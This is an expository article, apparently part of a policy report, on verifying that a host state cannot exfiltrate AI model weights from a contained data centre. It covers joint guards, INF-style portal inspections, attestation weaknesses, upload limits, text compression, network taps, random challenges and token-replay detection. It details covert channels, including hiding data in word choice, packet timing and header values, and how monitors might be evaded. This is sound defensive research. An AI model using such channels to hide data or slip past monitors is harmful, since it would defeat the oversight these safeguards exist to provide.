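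The verifier would want overlapping monitoring systems. A set of cameras that fails for one hour in every thousand would leave the site unwatched for about 44 hours over five years. A second set, equally reliable and failing independently, would reduce the expected gap to under three minutes. The host could make both sets fail together by cutting their power, so each would need its own batteries, and the doors would have to stay locked until both were working again.

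Inventories can still account for the hardware that could carry a copy. Krawec's equivalent of the nuclear inventory is a confidential report listing all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and storage units. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand such reports. The parties to a containment agreement could create such a body, number every storage device on the site and track each one until it is destroyed. This would reveal a missing drive but not one that somebody had smuggled in and out again, so guards would have to search people on the way in as well as on the way out.

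### Permanent inspectors at the gate

The closest precedent for watching a site's exits is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned a class of land-based missiles that included the SS-20. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the Americans needed to know that no SS-20s were leaving in SS-25 canisters.

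Under the INF Treaty, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country, day and night, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored a rocket-motor factory at Magna, Utah.

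American inspectors at Votkinsk weighed and measured railcars, and later used an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the missiles inside. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so these checks were meant to detect a difference of 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

The inspectors at Magna had the advantage of looking for something large. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, but they only had to measure cargo that might exceed 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. They could let an ordinary car go after a glance, while *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes the Soviets painstakingly inspecting every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned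 missile.

A 1 TB microSD card is 15 millimetres long, 11 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre thick. About 18 million of them would fill the space of the smallest missile stage the Soviets were looking for. NVIDIA's 1.6 TB version of Kimi K3 would fit on two cards. Guards at a containment site would therefore have to search every person, tool and bag of rubbish, and even a thorough search might miss a card.

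The INF Treaty also survived a long gap in its monitoring. The first American inspectors reached Votkinsk in July 1988, but CargoScan did not start regular work until the end of March 1990. On 1 March 1990 the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray a missile leaving the plant. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under constant American observation while their governments discussed the matter. On 9 March the Soviets ended that arrangement and opened the canister for a visual check, but two more missiles left the same day without an X-ray, over American objections, as the Federation of American Scientists records.

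US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, after which the X-rays began.

This worked rather well as a way of settling a dispute. Even if both missiles had been SS-20s, they would have been a small addition to a very large arsenal, and the Soviets would still have had to hide them. By contrast, one leaked copy of the weights would defeat containment completely. A containment agreement would therefore need a firm version of the 1 March holding arrangement, under which a disputed item stays on the site, with both sides watching it, until they agree.

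### Shared custody

Inspectors outside the gate can't reliably stop something as small as a copy of the weights from leaving, so the verifier needs a role inside the site. Under shared custody, neither the host nor the verifier could access the weights without the other. Nobody has built an AI data centre on this principle, but most of the parts are familiar.

The simplest part is joint guarding by the host and the verifier. The SL5 standard already requires at least two top-tier staff to be present in the secure area, but at an ordinary company both would have the same employer and answer to the same government. With one guard from each side at every door, each guard would watch for theft by the other side. A government could not order both guards to ignore a theft, though a thief could still bribe them both.

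Joint guards would search everyone who entered or left. They could require staff to change into clothing kept on the site, leave tools inside permanently and destroy broken drives while both sides watched. These measures are easier at a site with few staff, such as RAND's inference data centre. But a search that finds 90% of hidden memory cards still lets one attempt in ten succeed, and the host needs to succeed only once. The site therefore has to make it very hard to copy the weights onto a card, using locked machines that accept no removable storage, and treat the search as a last precaution.

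Joint control of the encryption keys would protect the stored copies. In the simplest scheme, the host and the verifier each hold a string of random-looking digits and must combine the two to get the key. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key. A stolen drive would then be useless, and the host would need the verifier's cooperation to load the model on a new machine.

Splitting the key doesn't protect the decrypted copy that the machines are using, and it is useless if somebody has kept an unencrypted copy from before the split. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the leading developer Anthropic, suggests isolating the weights of dangerous models from the start of pre-training, so that even the company that owns the model never has direct access to them. This would prevent such earlier copies. It is meant to protect the owner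 from theft, but it would serve a verifier equally well.

Inspection would have to begin during construction, because a hidden cable or an extra storage device is much harder to find once the walls are closed. The verifier would want to see the plans, watch the work and examine the equipment before anyone installed it. The host could order more units than it needed, so that the verifier could take some apart without damaging equipment the site will use. If the verifier chose these units at random, the host couldn't know which ones to leave free of tampering. Much of this is no longer possible if the data centre was built before the agreement.

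Finally, the machines could sit inside protective enclosures. Tamper-evident protection, including seals and video surveillance, shows that somebody has interfered with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high, with one to five years of work. A tamper-proof enclosure also disables the chip when somebody breaks in, and they rate its feasibility as medium over the same period. Both could partly use existing chips, provided inspectors have temporary access to them.

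Tamper-evident protection in an unguarded building may reveal a theft too late to stop it, but joint guards could respond at once. If opening an enclosure immediately sets off an alarm, and reaching the hardware inside takes longer than the guards need to arrive, they can stop the theft.

### Trust in the chips

Many proposals would use attestation, in which chips produce signed reports of the software they are running. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems already do this. The hardware takes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key, so a verifier in another country can compare it with the fingerprint of the approved program.

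For this to work, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, whoever provides the hardware must guarantee that the secret key has not leaked and that the hardware takes the fingerprint correctly, because an attacker with the key could forge the report. They also warn that outsiders may struggle to check the limits on what a provider's staff can do. A commercial customer can reasonably accept a cloud company's guarantee on these points, perhaps with an independent review, but under an agreement the guarantee would come from the host state.

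Physical access is the greatest difficulty. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists as serious limitations of current protected hardware that it is not secure against physical attacks and that trust in its attestation rests on the manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a physical attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from current Intel processors. With those keys, they could forge attestation reports that passed the normal checks.

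A valid report therefore shows only that whoever produced it had the right key. If the host could have extracted that key, the verifier can't tell whether the report came from a protected chip or an ordinary computer.

The importance of the second limitation depends on who made the chips. A Chinese verifier at an American site would have to trust NVIDIA, a company under the host's jurisdiction. At a Chinese site with the same chips, an American verifier might be willing to trust NVIDIA, but the host would worry that the company had hidden something in them. Scher and Thiergart extend the concern to the rest of the supply chain, including the companies that fabricate the chips and supply the memory. They write that a security plan that has to withstand leading states must account for deliberate flaws in hardware, which most plans can ignore.

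*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips, describes how to build trust in a design that one country has already produced. The design's owners would share the documents and source code and go through every design decision with experts from the other side. The experts would investigate any suspicious choice that the owners couldn't justify. Any flaws found would be worked around, then corrected in the next generation of the hardware.

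Even if a chip's design is sound, the factory may not have followed it. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scan of a finished chip's layout matches the code that describes its design as an open research problem. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) consider attacks at every stage from design to manufacture and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets.

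Sorting chips by importance would suit a containment site, where the chips that hold keys or control the exits matter most. These chips are relatively few and don't have to be fast. Scher and Thiergart point to existing open-source security processors as a partial precedent, although these perform far below AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined, which engineers could attach to AI chips that neither side fully trusts.

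For the next few years, it is safest to assume that a site's AI chips can't be trusted. Scher and Thiergart think that several layers of standard security might still be enough. Guards, locked rooms and control of the exits would then provide most of the protection, and attestation would be a useful extra check that would take the host some effort to fake.

### The risk of spying by inspectors

Shared custody would bring foreign officials close to some of the host's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the general problem that a state may believe the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Containment makes the problem worse, because inspectors who study a site's defences closely enough to approve them may also learn how to get past them.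 If the verifier stole the weights, a copy would exist outside the site, just as if the host had taken one.

The INF inspectors faced the same suspicion and worked under strict limits. American officials examined the Soviets' prefabricated monitoring buildings at the airport before the buildings went on to Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An American general said Soviet inspectors would always have escorts, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". At Votkinsk the Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead to leave it. The quarrel over CargoScan also arose partly because the Soviets were wary of what its X-rays might reveal about the missile's design, according to The Moscow Times (2015). The compromise met their concerns and still let the Americans check everything the treaty entitled them to check.

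Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who need to see a host's code might have to live on the site, as inspectors did at Votkinsk, but under stricter terms that restrict their contact with home for a time. If AI were advancing quickly, the secrets they had learned could be out of date within months or a couple of years. This arrangement suits code better than weights, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid may still be able to do so years later.

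Inspectors also have to be able to report a violation, so they can't be cut off completely, but reporting needs very little bandwidth. A daily message that meant only "all is well" or "come and look" would carry one bit, and sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 22 billion years. Ideas are harder to contain, because a competent engineer who couldn't memorise a trillion weights could still remember a new training method after one afternoon with the code. This is a good reason to keep inspectors away from the code unless they need it.

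Another option is to let machines examine the sensitive material. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate, mutually verified data centre to process the confidential records. The verifier would receive the result of an agreed check, such as whether a computation followed the rules, without seeing the model or the data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools of this kind could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

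The separate data centre would need protection from both sides, and both would have to trust its chips, so it would have many of the same problems on a smaller scale. Scher and Thiergart think that creating one could take years of collaboration. Some monitoring devices can work without a processor that both sides trust, but only for certain tasks.

The host has less to fear from physical checks than from network monitoring. A foreign guard can search a technician, check a seal or witness the destruction of a drive without reading any code or user requests. The verifier could therefore have considerable control over what people carry out of the building while learning very little about the work inside. It can't police the network links this way, because the host's legitimate outputs would leave by the same route as any stolen weights.

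## Limiting how much data can leave

People outside the site can use the model only if its network links stay open, but the parties can limit how much data passes through those links. A leading model's weights take up a terabyte or more, while a typical written answer takes up only a few kilobytes, so a link can be fast enough to send answers but far too slow to send the weights. If the total data the site can send out is smaller than the weights file, the weights can't leave over the network, even if an attacker controls every server inside.

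### The time needed to leak a file

The basic calculation is a division:

time to leak = file size ÷ rate available to the leaker

Copying the 1.6 TB version of Kimi K3 out of the data centre would take about two minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but more than four years at 1 gigabyte (GB) a day.

A limit can apply to the rate at which data leaves or to the total amount sent over the model's lifetime. If the total allowed is smaller than the weights file, the complete file cannot leak over the network. A rate limit only delays a complete leak, because the recipient can store the pieces until they have them all.

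Limits that only slow a theft are still useful to a company, because they give it more time to notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. It wants to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being noticed. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

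*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how slowing a leak makes it more likely to be detected. If defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing the leak each day, the chance that it runs undetected for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 10-day leak succeeds about 90% of the time and a 250-day leak about 8% of the time. Under an agreement, the host's security staff may be helping with the leak, so *p* should include only the verifier's chance of noticing it.

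A thief can normally use only part of the permitted data rate, because genuine answers take up most of it. If an outsider replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, customers would complain within minutes. But a host that wants to cheat may be its own customer, in which case nobody would need to complain. Unless the verifier checks the content of the answers, it should assume that the whole permitted rate could be used to leak the weights.

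Limiting how much data can leave also protects only large secrets. An encryption key is a few dozen bytes long and would pass through any usable link immediately. If the host already had an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, it would need only the key to decrypt them.

### Greenblatt's calculation

How low the limit can be depends on how much the users need to receive. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, considered whether a company could serve the public under a limit smaller than its model. He took an imaginary GPT-6 as his example. He supposed that GPT-4 came to about 1 TB when compressed and that each later generation would have ten times as many parameters, which makes GPT-6 a file of 100 TB, or 10^14 bytes. He then supposed that it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

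8 × 10^9 people × 10^5 tokens = 8 × 10^14 tokens

8 × 10^14 tokens × 0.1 bits per token = 8 × 10^13 bits = 10^13 bytes

Eight billion books would take up a tenth as much space as the model's weights. If the company capped the model's lifetime output at twice that amount, a thief who took over the entire link could steal only a fifth of the weights.

The number of books is more realistic than it sounds. Greenblatt also estimated output from OpenAI's reported 100 billion words a day, assuming that GPT-4 produced a tenth of them and that the total would grow tenfold with each model generation. The result was 2 × 10^14 tokens in six months.

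He also had an economic reason to expect outputs and weights to be of similar size. A developer that spent far more on running its best model than on training it would probably do better to train a stronger one. The number of tokens a model processes in its lifetime should therefore be within a factor of ten or a hundred of the number it was trained on, which is about 20 per parameter by a common rule of thumb. Most of the tokens it processes are also input, which doesn't have to leave the site.

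The argument is weaker for smaller models. Developers train these on more text than the rule suggests, because the extra training is worthwhile for a small model that will answer many requests.

The most optimistic assumption in the example is 0.1 bits per token. Without compression, a token takes about 17 bits, which would make the books 17 times the size of the weights. Fabien Roger ran an experiment for Greenblatt's post with small, older models and got below 1 bit per token, but the method seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be the same size as the weights, leaving no margin.

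Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such limits could relatively cheaply ensure that nobody could take the weights without breaching the site's physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that serious work on compression and limits would at least provide a useful layer of defence. He said he was not a security expert and had written the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion.

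He later became less optimistic because developers, particularly OpenAI, had moved towards smaller models. From the speed of OpenAI's o1-mini he guessed, with very low confidence, that it had around 100 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 100 GB, a thousandth of the file in his example. Newer models partly make up for this because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the user doesn't need to receive that reasoning.

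Some models have since become larger again, but Kimi K3's 1.6 TB is still only about a sixtieth of Greenblatt's imaginary file.

### Compressing answers with a weaker model

Compression works here because a weaker model can guess much of what a stronger one is about to write. One copy of the weaker model runs inside the site and an identical copy runs outside. Both have the user's prompt and the answer so far, so both calculate the same probabilities for the next token, and the site needs to send only enough information to correct the guess. Under an ideal code, the cost of a token is

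bits = log2(1 ÷ probability that the weaker model gave it)

A token takes 0.15 bits to encode if the weaker model gave it a 90% chance, and about 10 bits if the chance was one in a thousand. The weaker model has to be one that nobody minds losing, such as one already available for download.

When messages are this small, their headers can be larger than their text. Greenblatt gave the example of a message carrying ten tokens for each of 128 users. At 0.1 bits per token, the text would take 128 bits, and standard internet headers would add at least 320. He suggested designing a protocol with smaller headers for this purpose.

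Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much text can be compressed. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. They first tried lossless compression, which restores the original text exactly, on real conversations between people and chatbots. Using a small public model to predict the text, they shrank it to 18% of its original size. They then trained small add-ons for the model, each for one subject, which reduced this to 9%. Programming and technical text improved most, from 28% to 10%.

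Nine per cent is roughly 1.5 bits per token, about 15 times what Greenblatt had hoped for. At that rate, the eight billion books would be 50 per cent larger than the weights.

A site can send less data if the user doesn't need the original wording. Rinberg and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites to about 3% of the original size. Rewriting seems acceptable for many questions, but less so when someone needs the exact text of a contract or a long program. The researchers warn that errors from rewriting could compound in later work, and that users might not realise they had received a rewritten answer.

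Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Opus can get the questions by running a copy of Haiku inside the site, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave. Together they are 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full response.

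Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on easier tests with this method, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, much of the improvement didn't come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19% of these problems in school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On a very hard general exam the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in ordinary use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten made little difference. The method sends very little data, but so far it also conveys little of the stronger model's knowledge.

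*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by one of the researchers, uses these results to calculate how long a model's weights would take to leak. The calculation assumes a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of text a day and a thief who can use the whole link. The times are rounded down.

| Method | Size after compression | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
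| Small public model as predictor | 18% | 5 days |
| Predictor with subject add-ons | 9% | 10 days |
| Brief rewrite, then compression | About 3% | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 days |

The last row supposes that ten answers would always be enough, and the post is clear that the method isn't ready for use.

The daily terabyte is a rough guess at OpenAI's output, scaled up from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, but the post mistakenly gives 500 GB. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 4 TB a day. The post also assumes that half of all tokens are outputs, though a commenter thought 10% more plausible. With both changes the estimate is 0.8 TB a day, so the original figure is reasonable.

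### The ratio of outputs to weights in 2026

The hardware limit at the edge of an SL5 weight enclave relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where they are not, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls.

The operator could reduce how much data has to leave the enclave. It could move machines that need a lot of data inside, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It could also remove the model's reasoning from each answer and combine many results into one before sending them out. In research, the strongest model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside could write the code.

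Whether the assumption holds depends on the model and its use. The first case is a small model with very heavy use. Google's own models process 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the growth at 40% in three months. At 32 billion a minute, the models process 46 trillion tokens a day. If a tenth are outputs, at 2 bytes each, about 9.2 TB of text leaves every day.

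Suppose all this traffic came from one site running a 100 GB model. A thief with the whole link could take the weights in 16 minutes. Losslessly compressing the traffic to 9% of its size, and cutting the link's capacity to match, would extend this to about three hours. Even the yes-or-no method, if it worked every time, would extend it to less than three days. This case is deliberately harsh, because Google spreads the work over several models and many buildings. But if ten sites shared the load and the thief was at only one, the weights could still leave in little more than a day over a link sized for compressed traffic.

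As an example of light use, the blog post reports that the requests and AI agents of about 20 AI safety researchers produced about 5 GB of output a week, or 0.7 GB a day. If they were the only users of a large model such as the 1.6 TB version of Kimi K3, and outgoing data were limited to their average use, copying the file out would take six years without compression. With lossless compression, it would take more than 60 years.

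A thousand people working at the same rate would need 36 GB a day. At that limit, the file could leave in 45 days, or about 16 months with compression. So a limit can work well for a small government programme, but a large one would already have to reduce the data it sends out.

Both examples set the limit at average use, but real traffic comes in bursts. A site can allow short peaks while capping the daily total, though it would still need some spare capacity for busy days.

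The verifier also has to decide how long the limit must hold. The blog post treats a leak that takes about two years as harmless, because by then a company would have meaningfully different models and the old weights would matter less. This reasoning would be weaker under an agreement that slowed AI development, because a model that was among the most capable in the world when the parties signed might still be so five years later.

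To keep 1.6 TB of model weights from leaving within five years, the site could send out at most 0.88 GB a day, or about 81 kilobits per second, not much faster than a 1990s dial-up modem. With lossless compression, that is enough for 4.7 billion tokens a day. But the host can also compress the weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller, so the limit might have to be lower by the same factor. A limit 100 times lower would still allow 47 million tokens a day, or 47,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

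Those numbers would rule out a public chatbot but not a team that repairs a country's software. They assume that the secret is a large file. If the host had adapted a publicly available model for some dangerous purpose, only the changes would be secret, and these can fit in an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. At 1 GB a day, a 100-megabyte add-on would take 2.4 hours to copy out.

A limit on volume suits an agreement partly because inspectors can check it without learning any secrets. According to the blog post, the mechanism could take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just be the capacity of a wire. The host and the verifier could both examine such a device, seal it and count the bytes passing through it without reading them. They would also have to make sure that no other cable left the building.

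Counting the bytes that leave doesn't show what they contain. A program for breaking into a power grid might be a few kilobytes, and even the strictest limit described here would let it through in seconds.

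## Checking the data that is allowed out

Someone has to check the contents of outgoing data to catch a small forbidden program, or a piece of the weights hidden in an ordinary answer. But hosts are unlikely to let a foreign government read everything their own officials ask a model. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap to address this problem by giving the verifier fingerprints of all the data that crosses the site's boundary. The verifier can later pick fingerprints at random and require the host to submit the matching data to a sealed room, where computers check it without showing it to the verifier.

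### Recording traffic without reading it

Every link between the data centre and the outside world has to run through a tap, which sits on the cable just inside the point where the site decrypts internet traffic. If the site also encrypts traffic between its own machines, the taps fingerprint the encrypted data, and the host keeps the keys so that a checker can decrypt it later.

Data travels over a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as part of an answer, and a header with the information needed to deliver it. A sender can choose some header values freely and could hide messages in them. Even a choice between two port numbers, which label the ends of a connection, conveys one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The tap therefore overwrites these values in every packet and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still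 reach the right place.

The new values have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess some of them could hijack a connection. But if either side chose them alone, it could hide messages in them. The host and the verifier therefore produce them together. Each side's device commits to a random number before it learns the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the tap combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The devices do this in bulk ahead of time to avoid delaying packets.

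A sender could also hide a message in the gaps between packets, or in slight variations in the light that carries them through an optical fibre. To remove such signals, the tap holds the packets for a moment and sends them out again on a fixed schedule. The order of packets is harder to deal with, because the host controls all the connections and could encode a message in how it interleaves their packets. Cankaya and colleagues would fix the number of packets each connection sends in each short period and the order in which they leave. The host could then send signals only by opening and closing connections.

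The tap also computes a hash of the payloads in each group of packets. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that identifies the data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, over a separate fibre, and the host stores the data. Because the verifier has the hash from the start, the host can't later replace a suspicious answer with an innocent one.

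The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, so the host may suspect that the processor also sends out secrets. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two without any electronics, gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own data and compares them. A device under the host's control then re-sends the hashes at a steady pace to remove any signal in their timing, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device hasn't altered them. In the same way, both sides can watch the packets leaving the tap and check that the headers contain the agreed random values.

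The two sides therefore need to agree only on the splitters and similar simple parts, not on a chip. The simplest splitters are just fused strands of glass, which an inspector can examine with a microscope (Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI).

Hashes protect the host's privacy only if they cover enough text. If each one covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so entries in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

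The host has to keep the data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips working at full speed would produce at most 1.26 million terabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a site, and most of it is avoidable, since the estimate allows 200 bytes of packaging for every token. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the taps would add less than 0.01% to the cost of building the data centre. This assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the volume of the answers, but what crosses the boundary of an AI data centre is still an open question.

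The complete device is an untested design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link runs at 100 gigabits per second. The parts have good precedents. The German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to timestamp trades, and other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that work at 100 gigabits per second. But each of those devices had a single owner who trusted it. Nobody has shown that two hostile governments could install such a tap, power it and agree on what happens when their processors produce different results. A small demonstration should take a few engineers a few months.

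### Challenging the host to explain a record

To check the records, the verifier picks some hashes and asks the host to produce the data behind them. In Cankaya's working paper, the check happens in a sealed room inside the host's data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers, including one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks that the data matches the hash, repeats the computation that supposedly produced it, and looks for forbidden uses. The room releases a result only if all the sets agree. The verifier learns whether the record passed, but not what the user asked.

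If the host can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the host may have cheated, or a machine may have malfunctioned. A disagreement between the sets of computers could also have either cause. The parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating both kinds of mismatch.

The verifier doesn't have to challenge every record. If the host has misreported a fraction *p* of its records and the verifier picks *k* of them at random, then

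chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreports 0.1% of its records. That chance is almost the same for a trillion records as for a million. The verifier can also return to old hashes years later with better software, so cheating that escapes today's checks could still be discovered.

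Leaking the weights slowly doesn't help the host much against random challenges. Suppose a site sends out 1 TB of text a day, the verifier makes 3,200 challenges a day, and the host replaces 0.1% of the records with pieces of a 1 TB model. The leak takes 1,000 days, and the verifier finds an average of 3.2 false records a day, or 3,200 in all. If the host halves the rate, the leak takes twice as long and the expected total is still 3,200. Even if the host first compressed the weights to a hundredth of their size, the verifier would still find about 32 false records on average.

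These challenges are unlikely to catch a rare offence. At 2 kilobytes per record, this site sends out 500 million records a day, so a single answer containing an attack program has about one chance in 156,000 of being challenged. A verifier that wants to catch individual answers needs software on the site that screens all of them. Alternatively, the site could be small. If it sent out 47,000 answers a day, the same 3,200 challenges would cover about 7% of them.

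The calculation for slow leaks also assumes that the checkers can recognise a false record. They would notice raw weights, which look nothing like an answer. Rinberg and colleagues consider simple filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable text, but a careful leaker can evade these by hiding data in the choice between ordinary words. The altered answer would read normally and its hash would match, so the checkers would have to know which words the model would have chosen to detect the change.

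### Replaying an answer

Checkers can often tell whether an answer really came from the model by replaying it. The software picks each token with a draw that looks random but is computed from a starting number, the seed. If the checkers run the same model with the same prompt and seed, they should get the same answer, token for token. Without this check, a leaker who controls the server can send any token, and with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each one can carry roughly 17 bits of hidden data.

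Replaying an answer takes less computing time than producing it. The verifier already has the full text, so it can calculate the probabilities for every position in a single pass instead of token by token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently when the texts are short. The verifier also needs to replay only a sample of the answers.

Checking is difficult because the same computation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the total very slightly. An AI chip may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. This rarely affects the answer, but it can change which token the model chooses when two are almost tied. Every later token may then differ too, so the checkers compare each token with the one the model would have chosen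 given the text actually sent before it.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this noise by giving OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. When they arranged the answers in a tree, about 95% of the points had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. For a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had only one. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from running a busy commercial service rather than from the model itself.

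The checkers have to tolerate some mismatches, or they would constantly accuse honest hosts, and a leaker can hide data in those mismatches. The residual capacity is the amount of data that can still get out this way. To estimate it, Rinberg and colleagues calculated how plausibly numerical noise could explain each token, given the seed. They classed plausible tokens as safe. An implausible token was "suspicious" if the model had ranked it among its top few candidates, and "dangerous" if it had not. They then counted the tokens that could pass at each position. A leaker could convey at most two bits where four tokens could pass, and nothing where only one could.

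The tests covered two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the original capacity for leaking data remained, so a leak would take more than 200 times as long. If a site sends out 1 TB of text a day, copying out a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The results were only slightly worse with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

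The paper's figure of "1000Gb" of traffic a day must mean gigabytes, although "Gb" normally means gigabits. At 1000 gigabits a day, copying 1 TB would take eight days even without any checks. The paper is also inconsistent about the false alarm rate. The abstract puts it below 10^-2, or one token in 100, but the list of contributions gives 10^-2 per cent, or one in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. An honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false alarms at the higher rate, but only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate.

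Even the lower rate is a problem for a busy site. A terabyte of text is about 500 billion tokens, so checking every token would wrongly flag 50 million a day, which is too many to investigate. Rinberg and colleagues say that operators need to combine the evidence from many tokens, but they leave the method to each operator because the best one depends on how the attacker spreads out the leak.

Their estimate also depends on conditions that a host might try to undermine. The checking computers must be trustworthy, the logs must be complete, and the leaker must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the checkers will replay. Taps and sealed rooms could meet most of these conditions, and the joint random numbers that Cankaya and colleagues use for packet headers could also provide the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that the leaker might still search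 for prompts that produce unusually many near-ties.

### Adding up weak evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a way to combine the evidence by keeping a running score for a server and updating it after each answer. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent.

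They look for mismatches at positions where the token that the seed called for had a clear lead over its nearest rival, since noise seldom explains those. The score starts at 1, and the update is

new score = old score × (1 + λ(*A* − *q*))

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ sets how strongly the score reacts, and the monitor chooses it using only earlier answers. For an honest server, *A* averages no more than *q*, so the score isn't expected to grow. If mismatches become more common than *q*, the score grows and the growth compounds. The researchers keep seven scores, each with a different definition of a clear lead, and average them.

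The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200 on an honest server, even if the monitoring never stops. Adding another 0.5% for the risk of having set *q* too low gives a 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm. This limit is more useful to a verifier than a false-alarm rate per token, because one accusation against an honest government could damage the whole agreement.

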